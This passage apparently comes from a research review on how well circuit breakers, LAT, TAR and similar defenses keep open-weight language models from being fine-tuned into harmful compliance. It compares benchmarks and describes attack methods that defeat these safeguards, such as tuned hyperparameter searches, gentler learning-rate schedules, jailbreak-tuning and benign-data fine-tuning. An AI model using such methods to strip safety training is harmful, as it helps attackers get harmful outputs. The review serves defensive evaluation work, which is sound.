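More examples also meant more steps here, so we can't tell whether Tulu needed a greater variety of examples or just longer training. We also can't conclude from the 6 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and the 16.7 for Llama 3.2 3B that the larger model is weaker, because Lee and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate twenty times as high and counted missing refusals rather than harmful answers.

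### Resistance as a formal condition

Rosati and colleagues turned the idea of a budget into a definition. Let $f(M_t)$ be the harmfulness of a model after $t$ steps of harmful fine-tuning, and let $\varphi$ be the highest level the defender accepts. A model has strong resistance if

$$f(M_t)\le\varphi\quad\text{for every } t$$

so that no amount of fine-tuning pushes it past the limit. Weak resistance allows the model to cross the limit eventually, but the defender tries to make this take as many steps as possible, ideally more than the attacker can afford. With ASR as the measure of harm, strong resistance means that there is no onset, and weak resistance means that the onset is later than the attacker's budget.

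Weak resistance is the more realistic aim for open-weight models. To achieve strong resistance, Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. Neither RR nor LAT uses such methods.

They add three conditions that rule out some unhelpful ways of delaying an attack. Stability requires that the defended model still perform about as well on harmless tasks. Generalization requires that the defense work against harmful examples the defender never had. Trainability, which they treat as optional, requires that harmless fine-tuning take about as many steps as before. A defense that made all learning five times slower would raise the onset fivefold, but it would also give ordinary users a reason to remove it, and some of them would probably publish the method.

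### How small choices change the result

Qi and colleagues tested how reliable such measurements are by repeating published evaluations of two defenses: TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and Representation Noising (RepNoise), a relative of RR that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. They mostly kept the released models and the original attacks, and changed one detail at a time.

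The original RepNoise evaluation used a fixed order of training examples, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-Chat after the same attack.

A later evaluation of TAR used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and a third recovered about 45% accuracy. The later evaluation ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%. The model scored 71% before TAR.

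An attacker can repeat a failed run, so a defense that makes attacks unreliable adds less cost than its average result suggests. If each run succeeds with probability 0.2, an attacker needs five runs on average, which multiplies the expected cost by five. That increase is useful, but much smaller than one failed run in an evaluation would suggest.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training programs with a widely used one, the attacks became more consistent and generally more successful. They found that the original RepNoise program had computed the loss on the prompts and the padding that fills out short examples, instead of only on the answers.

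Small changes to the attack settings could also defeat TAR. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, its gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps damaged the model so badly that training never recovered. When they changed only the learning rate schedule so that training began more gently, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's apparent resistance to a thousand steps may therefore have depended largely on the first few. This is a concern for tests of five or ten steps, because a high early loss caused by unstable training can look like resistance.

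Sometimes the problem was how the evaluators scored the model. An early version of TAR scored around 25% on WMDP-Bio with the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version of TAR did not have this problem, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 5%, compared with 74% for the original model, a large loss that the first TAR evaluation had missed.

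Averages can hide a successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's mean result over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same procedure with the same data. Only two used LoRA, and these largely broke the defense. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two bring it to 65%, the mean is about 28%, which looks like near-total success for the defender even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

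Counting harmful examples fails to measure an attack that uses none. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 examples that contained no harmful requests, and it recovered much of its ability to answer harmful requests.

### When a delay is meaningful

We should say that a defense meaningfully delays harmful fine-tuning only if the attack takes more resources than it does against an undefended model, the total is large enough to matter to an attacker, and the defense still holds when the attacker tunes the attack.

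The ratio is the defended model's onset divided by the onset of the same model with only standard refusal training. Both measurements need the same examples, batch size, learning rate, judge and threshold, and each needs several seeds. If a defended Llama has an onset of 30 steps and the same Llama with only refusal training has an onset of 25, the ratio is 1.2. Dividing by the 10.0 steps for Gemma 2 2B instead would give 3 and overstate the effect of the defense. If the defended model never breaks during the test, the result is a lower bound on the ratio.

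A defense can multiply the number of steps an attack needs and still add very little computing time. Qi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples takes about $8.8\times10^{15}$ operations. If one Nvidia H100, the GPU they used, sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, the run takes 22 seconds. Raising the onset from 10 steps to 100 at a batch size of 4 would be a tenfold delay, but it would add only about eight seconds. Even 5,000 steps at a batch size of 64, with texts like those in the TAR tests, would take that GPU only about three hours. For models of this size, a defense that works only by adding steps would have to add an enormous number of them to deter anyone through computing cost alone. A defense might do better by requiring data that are hard to get or expertise that few attackers have.

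Qi and colleagues compare this with safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar statement about a language model would specify the kinds of fine-tuning, the amount of data and the compute that the model withstands, so that a developer could judge whether this is enough.

Whether a small absolute delay is useful depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Lee and colleagues tested a defense for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, in which the company freezes the lower 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. After five harmful examples, refusal stayed between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.05 or less without freezing. The defense also held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25, and someone who wants to break the model can easily find another 15 examples. But when only five of a customer's 100 examples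 were harmful, as might happen by accident, refusal stayed between 0.74 and 0.92, and the model still learned the customer's task.

The last test is whether the delay survives an attacker who tries several settings and knows how the defense works. The relevant onset is then the earliest one that any attack $a$ within the budget achieves, so the ratio becomes

$$R=\frac{\min_a\, t_\tau^{\text{defended}}(a)}{\min_a\, t_\tau^{\text{undefended}}(a)}$$

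Suppose a default attack breaks the undefended model at step 10 and the defended one at step 100. If tuning the attack on each model reduces these to 5 and 8, the delay shrinks from tenfold to 1.6-fold. Tuning only the attack on the defended model would give 8 steps against 10, which would wrongly suggest that the defense made the model weaker. The budget should also limit the examples seen or the compute, since an attacker who only has to minimize steps can use larger batches. TamperBench's utility bound is another such limit.

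Rosati and colleagues recommend testing with learning rates that range from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, and with attacks designed for the defense. Lee and colleagues tried such an attack on their repair for Llama-3.1-8B, which deletes the two strongest directions from the attacker's update. After an ordinary attack with a hundred examples, the repair brought refusal back to between 0.26 and 0.66. When the attacker anticipated the repair and spread the update over more directions, refusal after the repair was zero in all three seeds.

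## Compliance after a few steps or a few hundred examples

Running the same harmful fine-tuning on each model is the most direct way to compare circuit breakers and LAT with standard refusal training. Che and colleagues did this with nine models, using attacks of at most 16 gradient steps. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer attack on four defended models and tested them along the way, which shows roughly when each defense failed.

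### Nine models and at most 16 steps

Che and colleagues ran their refusal experiments on nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One is Meta's original, which has standard refusal training. Two others have extra refusal training, and a fourth was trained to refuse even when a harmful answer has already begun. The RR model comes from Zou and colleagues, and the TAR model from Tamirisa and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues supplied their LAT model and a control trained to refuse without LAT. The ninth model is uncensored and answers any request.

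The LAT model had extra refusal training as well as LAT, so comparing it with the control comes closer to measuring the effect of LAT alone than comparing it with Meta's original would. The RR model has no such control.

Che and colleagues ran eleven kinds of attack, five of which work through the prompt. The other six tamper with the model by perturbing its input vectors, perturbing its activations, deleting the 15% of weights that seem least important, or fine-tuning it in one of three ways. They tried several amounts of fine-tuning, all with a batch size of 8.

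| Fine-tuning attack | Distinct examples | Gradient steps | Examples seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, harmful examples | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| LoRA, harmful examples | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Full, harmful examples | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| LoRA, harmful examples | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| LoRA, harmful examples (two versions) | 64 | 16 | 128 |
| LoRA, ordinary conversations | 64 | 16 | 128 |

These fine-tuning attacks take very little computation, even compared with prompt attacks. Che and colleagues needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (runs of the model on a text) to build a GCG prompt, plus 10 to 50 backward passes to compute gradients. Fine-tuning took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in length.

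All eight models with refusal training, including the RR and LAT models and even the TAR model, were vulnerable to tampering. On each of them, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks raised compliance more than the best of the five prompt attacks did. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs.

Che and colleagues report each result as an increase in harmful responses over the model's baseline on plain harmful requests, so a larger increase does not always mean a more compliant model. For example, a model that goes from 0.05 to 0.65 gains 0.60, while one that goes from 0.25 to 0.75 gains 0.50 but ends up more compliant. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on every model except the uncensored one, probably because that model's baseline left little room for an increase.

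Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that models that resist prompts well also resist fine-tuning well, though nine models are too few to rule it out. They did find that three underlying factors account for 96% of the variation in attack success, and that the largest factor moves the success of every attack in the same direction. This could mean that some models are more robust in general. But the uncensored model could produce much of the pattern by itself, since no attack can add much to its score.

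### What a short attack leaves open

If a model complies after a 16-step attack, it started complying at step 16 or earlier. This shows that the attack did not need many steps to overcome the defense, but it doesn't show whether the defense delayed compliance at all. The original model might have started complying at step 2 and the defended one at step 15, and their scores at step 16 could still be identical.

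*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) makes the same objection to evaluations that test a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

Testing several budgets helps a little in locating the onset of compliance. Suppose the original model complied after the 2-step attack, while a defended model still refused after 8 steps and complied after 16. Compliance would then begin at step 1 or 2 for the original and somewhere from step 9 to step 16 for the defended model, a ratio between 4.5 and 16. But the runs in the table are separate attacks that differ in more than the number of steps. The 2-step attack updated all the weights, whereas both 16-step attacks used LoRA and went through their examples twice. Any of these changes could account for a difference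 between the 2-step and 16-step results.

Che and colleagues attacked the LAT model with held-out harmful examples from Sheshadri and colleagues, who made the model. These examples may resemble the model's training data more than an outside attacker's would, so this is a weak test of whether LAT generalizes to unfamiliar attack data.

Tamirisa and colleagues also compared models at the end of an attack, and RR did worse than no added defense. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks on each version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 72.5% for the original, 84.8% for the RR version and 63.9% for the TAR version. The TAR version lost 1.7 points on MT-Bench.

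I would not put much weight on the exact gap.

The accompanying text puts the original, the RR model and another baseline all above 77%, which would narrow the difference between RR and the original to less than eight points. The HarmBench judge also tends to overrate the nonsense that rerouted models write, which may explain part of the difference. Still, these results give no sign that RR limits how compliant a model becomes by the end of an attack. RR could have delayed the loss of refusals without affecting the final scores if the attacks continued well after it failed.

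### A curve for circuit breakers

Chua and colleagues came closer to measuring a delay. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples and tested them every 20 training steps on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

Their own defense, HARC, is meant to stop attackers who can only write prompts. It relies on two directions in the model's activations. The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the same difference measured just before the model begins its answer. Chua and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks suppress one or both. For instance, a prompt that assigns the model a persona can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction active.

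HARC trains the model so that both directions become active on harmful requests. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, the loss on a harmful request is

$$L_h=\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\ m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

with the margin $m$ set to 0.5. If a persona prompt gives cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is $0+0.4=0.4$, and training pushes only the refusal cosine up. Further terms apply the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, train the model to write refusals, and keep its behavior on harmless text close to the original.

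Chua and colleagues compared HARC with three other defenses. One was supervised refusal training, which used the same harmful requests, refusals and number of steps as HARC but left out the terms for the two directions. The others were RR and Rep-Bend, which pushes activations on unsafe text away from their original values across many layers. The table shows how the four models performed before the attack and how many harmful examples it took to break them. The jailbreak score is an average over four prompt attacks. The original model scored 0.430 and refused 10.9% of the safe requests.

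| Defense | Jailbreak score before fine-tuning | Safe requests refused | Harmful examples to collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | about 160 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | about 160 |
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 0.120 | 11.3% | about 400 |
| Rep-Bend | 0.078 | 87.8% | no rise in ASR |

RR lasted about 2.5 times as long under fine-tuning as supervised refusal training. HARC had a better jailbreak score than RR but lasted no longer than refusal training, which is another reason not to infer resistance to fine-tuning from resistance to prompts.

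The number of steps is less certain, because Chua and colleagues give no batch size for the attack. The two figures would be 40 and 100 steps at a batch size of 4, or 160 and 400 at a batch size of 1. The ratio is 2.5 either way, if the batch size was the same for both models.

The batch size affects how precisely the ratio can be estimated. With four examples per step, testing every 20 steps means testing every 80 examples. A collapse first seen at 160 examples could have happened anywhere from 81 to 160, and one first seen at 400 anywhere from 321 to 400. The true ratio could then be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.9. With one example per step, the range would be only 2.4 to 2.8. Both ranges assume that 160 and 400 are exact, but Chua and colleagues describe them as approximate.

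These numbers also don't reflect a fixed threshold. For HARC, collapse means a return to "baseline behavior", at a point comparable to supervised refusal training. Chua and colleagues write that RR resists "partially" up to about 400 examples, so it had presumably lost some of its protection before then. An attacker who needs only occasional compliance might need fewer than 400.

The scoring adds to this uncertainty. In their jailbreak tests, Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to 0–1. They call the result an attack success rate, but a score of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers complied fully and the rest were refusals, or that every answer got a 3. If they scored the fine-tuning curve the same way, we can't read it as the share of requests the model answered.

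The extra 240 examples would delay the attack by only about five seconds on one H100, at the earlier estimate of 22 seconds per thousand examples. They may not require more data. The attack used prompts and harmful continuations that Chua and colleagues had collected to find HARC's directions, for which they had used 300 harmful prompts. If the attack drew on only those, a run of 400 examples must have included repeats, and 300 distinct examples were enough to break RR.

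The counts don't carry over to other attacks either. The largest attack by Che and colleagues used 128 examples, fewer than the 160 that broke supervised refusal training here, yet all of their refusal-trained models were vulnerable to the set of attacks that included it. They tested the public RR model, while Chua and colleagues trained their own on a newer version of Llama. It would be a mistake to assume that RR can generally withstand 400 examples.

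### Does a broader change last longer?

Chua and colleagues explain the result by how much of the model's activations each defense alters. HARC alters only a small subspace, spanned by the harmfulness and refusal directions, so an attacker can undo it by disturbing that subspace alone. RR can move the whole activation at two layers, and Rep-Bend's loss covers all layers. On this view, HARC is easy to remove because it alters so little, which is also why it preserves the model's other abilities.

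This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that short attacks do much of their damage through a few directions. But supervised refusal training fits the explanation less well. Its loss doesn't confine the changes to a small subspace, and the model still collapsed about as early as HARC. Perhaps refusal training changes only a few directions in practice, even though its loss allows more. Chua and colleagues infer the breadth of each change from the method's design and don't report a measurement that we could compare with the collapse points.

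Chua and colleagues discount the Rep-Bend result, even though it looks like the best evidence for the explanation, because the model refuses nearly everything. Rep-Bend makes the broadest change, and its ASR stayed at zero throughout the attack. But the model declined 87.8% of safe requests before the attack, and its instruction-following score fell from 0.521 to 0.268. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, and an attacker would have little reason to want it.

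Over-refusal does not fully explain why the Rep-Bend model kept refusing, though, because harmful fine-tuning trains a model to stop refusing, and in the earlier toy calculation it pushed harder against a more confident refusal. Rep-Bend may have damaged the model so much that it could no longer learn to give harmful answers within the attack's budget. If so, the model resisted because of a general loss of ability, and we could learn little from its resistance about whether a broad change can protect a model that still works.

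Over-refusal is a poor explanation for the RR result. The RR model refused 11.3% of safe requests, almost the same as the original model and less than half as many as the model with supervised refusal training, whose defense failed much sooner. The RR model also scored almost the same as the original on five tests of general ability, averaging 0.666 against 0.668. RR lasted longer than supervised refusal training despite using far fewer training examples, 2,400 (150 steps on batches of 16) compared with 96,000 (4,000 steps on batches of 24).

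Alternatively, fine-tuning may have to restore a rerouted model's coherence on harmful text as well as remove its refusals. A judge that rates content would give low scores to a model that had stopped refusing but still wrote nonsense, so the model's curve would rise later. We would need to read the RR model's answers at around 200 examples to distinguish this from the explanation based on breadth, checking whether they were refusals or failed attempts to comply. A broad change and a loss of coherence could both contribute.

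Without Rep-Bend, the evidence for the explanation is three models, one of which lasted longer. All three are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and they differ in their training data and adapters as well as in their losses. Chua and colleagues also trained RR on Qwen-2.5-7B, where it hardly worked even against prompts. Even after they increased the number of steps and the batch size and tried different layers, it lowered the jailbreak score only from 0.632 to 0.509. They ran the reported fine-tuning attack only on Llama, so a 2.5-fold delay on Qwen would be a guess.

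The attack used one setting and one source of examples. Those examples may have been unusually effective against HARC, since Chua and colleagues had used the same material to define the directions that HARC trains. We also don't know how much of RR's advantage would remain if the attacker tuned the settings to it, as Hossain and colleagues do for each model. A delay of 2.5 times is small enough that a better learning rate could plausibly remove it.

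Chua and colleagues also don't give a collapse point for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released, the model many attackers would start from. The "supervised refusal training" model in their comparison had extra training on top of Meta's own, so RR's advantage over the released model could be larger or smaller than 2.5. Jiang and colleagues broke smaller undefended models with 40 to 100 examples, but that range can't substitute for the missing collapse point because the models, data and threshold were different.

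### No comparable curve for LAT

Chua and colleagues did not test LAT, and Che and colleagues tested their LAT model only at the end of each short attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed followed LAT, RR and TAR versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through 500 steps of full fine-tuning, but they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio's biology questions, which a model can answer correctly while still refusing harmful requests. None of these studies shows how a LAT model's refusals change from step to step.

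Adding a refusal test to Dahlgren and Muhamed's setup would not be enough to find when compliance begins. They tested every 100 steps with a batch size of 8, so their first measurement after the attack started came at 800 examples. In the curve from Chua and colleagues, both refusal training and RR had collapsed well before that. A useful test would check the LAT model every few steps over the first few hundred examples and run the same attack on the control that Sheshadri and colleagues trained without LAT. Until someone does this, we can say that LAT did not keep a model safe from attacks of 16 steps or fewer, but not whether it withstood more steps than refusal training.

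## Attacks tuned to each defended model

Chua and colleagues measured the 2.5-fold delay for RR using one fine-tuning attack with one group of settings. Someone who downloads a model can try as many settings as they like, and the ones that work best on the original model may work badly on a defended version. Using the same attack on every model can therefore make a defense seem much stronger than it is.

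### Why a fixed attack can overrate a defense

Researchers usually start from an attack that already works on undefended models, so its learning rate and number of training steps suit those models. A defense changes the weights and can also change the size of the gradients. The old learning rate may then be too low to teach the defended model anything, or so high that it ruins the model. Either way, the harmfulness score stays low, and researchers attribute this to the defense instead of the poorly tuned attack.

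Suppose that attacks at a low, a medium and a high learning rate score 0.60, 0.85 and 0.80 on an undefended model, and 0.20, 0.35 and 0.80 on a defended one. A researcher who uses only the medium rate, because it works best on the undefended model, finds a gap of 0.50 between the two models. An attacker who tries all three rates scores up to 0.85 on the undefended model and 0.80 on the defended one, a gap of 0.05.

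A fixed attack can also be too weak to be a useful test. Hossain and colleagues wrote their own version of Booster, a defense that penalizes how much a single harmful gradient step would help an attacker. To check that it worked, they ran a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B with and without the defense. The StrongREJECT score was 0.03 with Booster and 0.18 without it. This sixfold reduction is reasonable evidence that the code has an effect, but an attack that scores only 0.18 on an undefended model provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

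A search over settings deals with both problems. If 5% of the settings that an attacker might plausibly choose would break a defended model, forty random choices all fail with probability $0.95^{40}\approx0.13$. If 10% of the settings work, the probability falls to about 0.015. At the earlier estimate of 22 seconds per thousand examples, forty runs of a thousand examples each take only about 15 minutes on one H100, plus scoring time.

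Taking the best of forty results inflates the score a little, because some of the variation between runs is random. This matters less when comparing defended and undefended models, since the undefended model's score is also the best of forty.

### The search in TamperBench

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, runs such a search for each model. It tests 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Two train it on harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, and a fifth uses harmful examples in a second language. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak prompt. The ninth optimizes input vectors and does not change the weights.

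Each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack was given 40 trials of up to 1,024 gradient steps each. The trials were run with Optuna, a program that chooses each new group of settings based on the results so far. The input-vector attack takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so its settings were fixed. Tuning the other eight attacks on 21 models took 6,720 fine-tuning runs.

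Each trial produced a StrongREJECT score and an accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. Hossain and colleagues kept the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials within their utility bound. The bound allows a 10% relative loss in accuracy, so a model that starts at 40% must keep at least 36%.

MMLU-Pro seems to be a fair stand-in for general ability here. In the 28 cases where an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least 10% between 79 and 89% of the time.

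Five of the 21 models are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all with weights published by the defenses' developers. They are RR, LAT, TAR, the contrastive variant of RR from Simko and colleagues, and ReFAT, whose developers simulated deleting its refusal direction during training.

### What the search found for RR and LAT

Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 on average across the malicious attacks and 0.88 under the worst one. The models defended with RR and LAT are among the 21 whose worst-case score exceeded 0.74, so neither defense lowered the worst-case score by more than 0.14.

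A score of 0.74 is also high in absolute terms. Even if a model refused nothing, its answers would need average ratings of almost 4 out of 5 for being specific and convincing, since $(3.96+3.96-2)/8=0.74$. The best attacks on RR and LAT scored at least this high while leaving the models with 90% or more of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. Fine-tuning can therefore make a rerouted model answer harmful requests coherently again instead of writing nonsense.

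The components of the score show the same pattern. After the malicious attacks, undefended Llama refused 10% of the harmful requests on average. RR, LAT, ReFAT and the contrastive variant refused roughly 9% to 13%, so Hossain and colleagues conclude that any resistance these four have doesn't come from extra refusals.

The StrongREJECT formula shows how little a difference of this size can do. Undefended Llama's answers had average ratings of 4.82 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing, which gives

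$$(1-0.10)\times\frac{4.82+4.75-2}{8}\approx0.85$$

With the same ratings and a refusal rate of 0.13, the score would be 0.82. A defended model could score much lower only if its answers were vaguer or less convincing.

An attacker needs only one method that works, but the averages indicate how much effort it takes to find one. If a model has a high worst case and a low average, the attacker would have to search harder for the right attack.

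Hossain and colleagues also changed their attacks between versions of the benchmark, and the contrastive variant's apparent advantage over undefended Llama shrank. In the earlier version, the LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, only 2% of the jailbreak-tuning data was harmful, and the variant averaged 0.25 below undefended Llama. The later version gave every harmful attack 1,350 examples, all harmful, and the gap was 0.06 (0.70 against 0.76) according to the smaller of the two scoring models. Other details changed as well, so the stronger attacks may not account for all of the difference, but the gap would be expected to shrink if the first attacks had been too weak.

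None of this contradicts the short delay in Chua and colleagues' curve, because the winning trial for a model might have lasted 16 steps or 1,024.

TamperBench also ran a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps, which is closer to a few-step test. It used this attack to tune Booster and one other defense, trying 30 configurations of each to find the one that held up best, but did not do the same for RR or LAT. The paper therefore gives good evidence that an attacker who trains for many steps can break both RR and LAT, but almost none about how few steps would be enough.

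### TAR refuses more but knows less

TAR is the only defended model that clearly kept more of its refusals than undefended Llama. After the malicious attacks, it refused 38% of the harmful requests, nearly four times the undefended rate. Its average score from the smaller scoring model was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for undefended Llama.

However, the TAR model had lost much of its general ability before any attack. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options and guessing gives about 10%. The other four defended models scored at least 40%. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model gave no letter, often writing out one of the options instead, and the grading program marked these responses wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by content, accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the gap between the TAR model and the others comes from wrong answers.

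The utility bound does not correct for this, because it compares the attacked model with the TAR model rather than with the original Llama. An attacked model that kept 90% of TAR's accuracy would pass with about 16% accuracy but be a much less useful assistant than an attacked RR model.

A weak model can also look resistant because its answers are poor. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often (0.12 and 0.10), but the small model wrote worse answers. Something similar probably explains part of TAR's result. If TAR's answers were as good as undefended Llama's whenever it complied, its extra refusals would lower the score from 0.76 to roughly 0.52. The measured score is 0.41, so TAR's low score seems to come from both longer-lasting refusals and an unwanted loss of ability.

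Dahlgren and Muhamed found a more extreme version of this when they fine-tuned a TAR model for 500 steps. They counted wrong answers to WMDP-Bio's biology questions as safe, and TAR's safety score averaged 0.917 over the run. It therefore answered only about 8% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%, so it must often have failed to pick a valid option. It also averaged only 0.144 on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so its safety score was high because it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions of any kind.

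### The comparison by TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues, who also tested R2D2 and RepNoise, found that the average attack success rate against RR was 21 points higher than against TAR and 12 points higher than against ordinary refusal training.

TAR's developers were proposing a rival to RR, and their test procedure favored TAR. To build its refusal version, they used preference optimization to make the model still prefer refusals after a simulated attack, and RR has no such step. They report that, for the project as a whole, they settled on many of the test attacks early and added others when they found something that broke an intermediate version of TAR. This is a sensible way to develop a defense, and it makes the test harder than a single fixed attack would. But it also means that they had revised TAR in response to attacks that RR's developers never saw.

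So the 21-point gap between TAR and RR is weak evidence of how much better TAR is in general. This objection applies less to the comparison of RR with ordinary refusal training, because Tamirisa and colleagues had no stake in which of those two did better. TAR was designed for this threat, but its advantage over ordinary refusal training is modest, at less than nine points.

An early version of TAR for restricting hazardous knowledge trained the model to maximize a simulated attacker's loss. The model learned to raise that loss sharply during the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps. A test that stopped after those first steps would have rated the defense highly, while a longer test would have shown that the attack recovered quickly.

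They then changed the objective to reward high entropy, so that the model would spread its probability evenly over many possible tokens after the simulated attack. With this objective, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in its run. Qi and colleagues' gentler attack showed that the finished TAR model's resistance still depended heavily on the first few steps of an attack.

### Why defenses erode under longer training

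An attacker who doesn't want to search over settings can simply keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that most defenses against harmful fine-tuning are vulnerable to this because of how their developers represent the attacker. They reviewed fifteen defenses and found four kinds of training objective.

Vaccine and several others train the model to stay aligned under the worst small disturbance. If $L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss for being safe and useful and $L_c$ is the part that concerns usefulness, the objective is

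$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances allowed. Depending on the method, $\delta$ changes the weights or the activations. RepNoise tries to strip useful structure from the activations on harmful text. TAR, Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack that takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and add a penalty that depends on the result:

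$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad\theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

TAR and Booster use the penalty to keep the attack from succeeding, while CTRAP uses it to make the model useless after an attack. SDD pursues the same goal as CTRAP without simulating an attack. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, so that unlearning this behavior should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

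All of these objectives cover a limited attacker, because the disturbance has a maximum size or the simulated attack has a fixed number of steps. Nothing enforces the protection after release. For example, if a defense guarantees refusals as long as no weight moves by more than 0.001, and each gradient step can move a weight by 0.00001, the guarantee covers the first hundred steps. The defender could train against larger weight changes, but the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released weights. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot rely on out-training the attacker.

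This argument shows only that the guarantee ends after step 100. The model may still refuse harmful requests at step 101, because training against a small set of attacks sometimes protects against larger ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does here.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA (which trains under small changes to the weights), an unlearning method adapted to refusals, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates, 72 runs in total, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models. Each run lasted 3,375 steps with a batch size of 8, or 27,000 examples counting repeats. They scored the model at 21 points during each run.

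This design, nearly the reverse of TamperBench's, keeps the settings fixed and varies only the length of training, so any failure comes from longer training rather than a better-designed attack.

In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though this counts rises in StrongREJECT score as small as 0.022. The average rise was 0.372. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so after this much training it made practically no difference which defense the model had, or whether it had one.

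Other runs ended differently, as these four examples at the highest learning rate show. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
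| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is the worst outcome for a defender because the model became both more harmful and more capable. In the VAA run on Qwen3, the attacker made the model comply with some requests but badly damaged it. VAA on Zephyr resisted the attack throughout at all three learning rates, but the defense had lowered the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. TAR also traded general ability for resistance. Nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack or one tuned to it.

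Zloczower and colleagues did not test RR or LAT, so their results are informative only to the extent that these methods resemble the defenses they tested. LAT's objective has the same form as Vaccine's, and both methods perturb the activations. LAT probably would not hold up well under an attack that defeated Vaccine, though it might do somewhat better because it aims its perturbations at specific harmful answers. RR is more like RepNoise, but none of the six tested defenses is of that kind, so the experiment is weaker evidence about RR.

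It is also poor evidence about the first few steps. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak over 337 steps, so at the tenth step it was only about 3% of the peak. A defended model that still refuses at that point may not have faced much of an attack. The curves show that, in most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data (1,125 steps) and over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Any delay from the defenses was usually small compared with the length of the run. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defenses may be noise.

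### Claimed and independently tested resistance

If fixed attacks and short budgets make defenses look stronger than they are, developers should report more resistance than outside testers find. A 2025 review of open problems in open-weight model safety, by Casper, O'Brien and others, found such a gap. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the review, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred.

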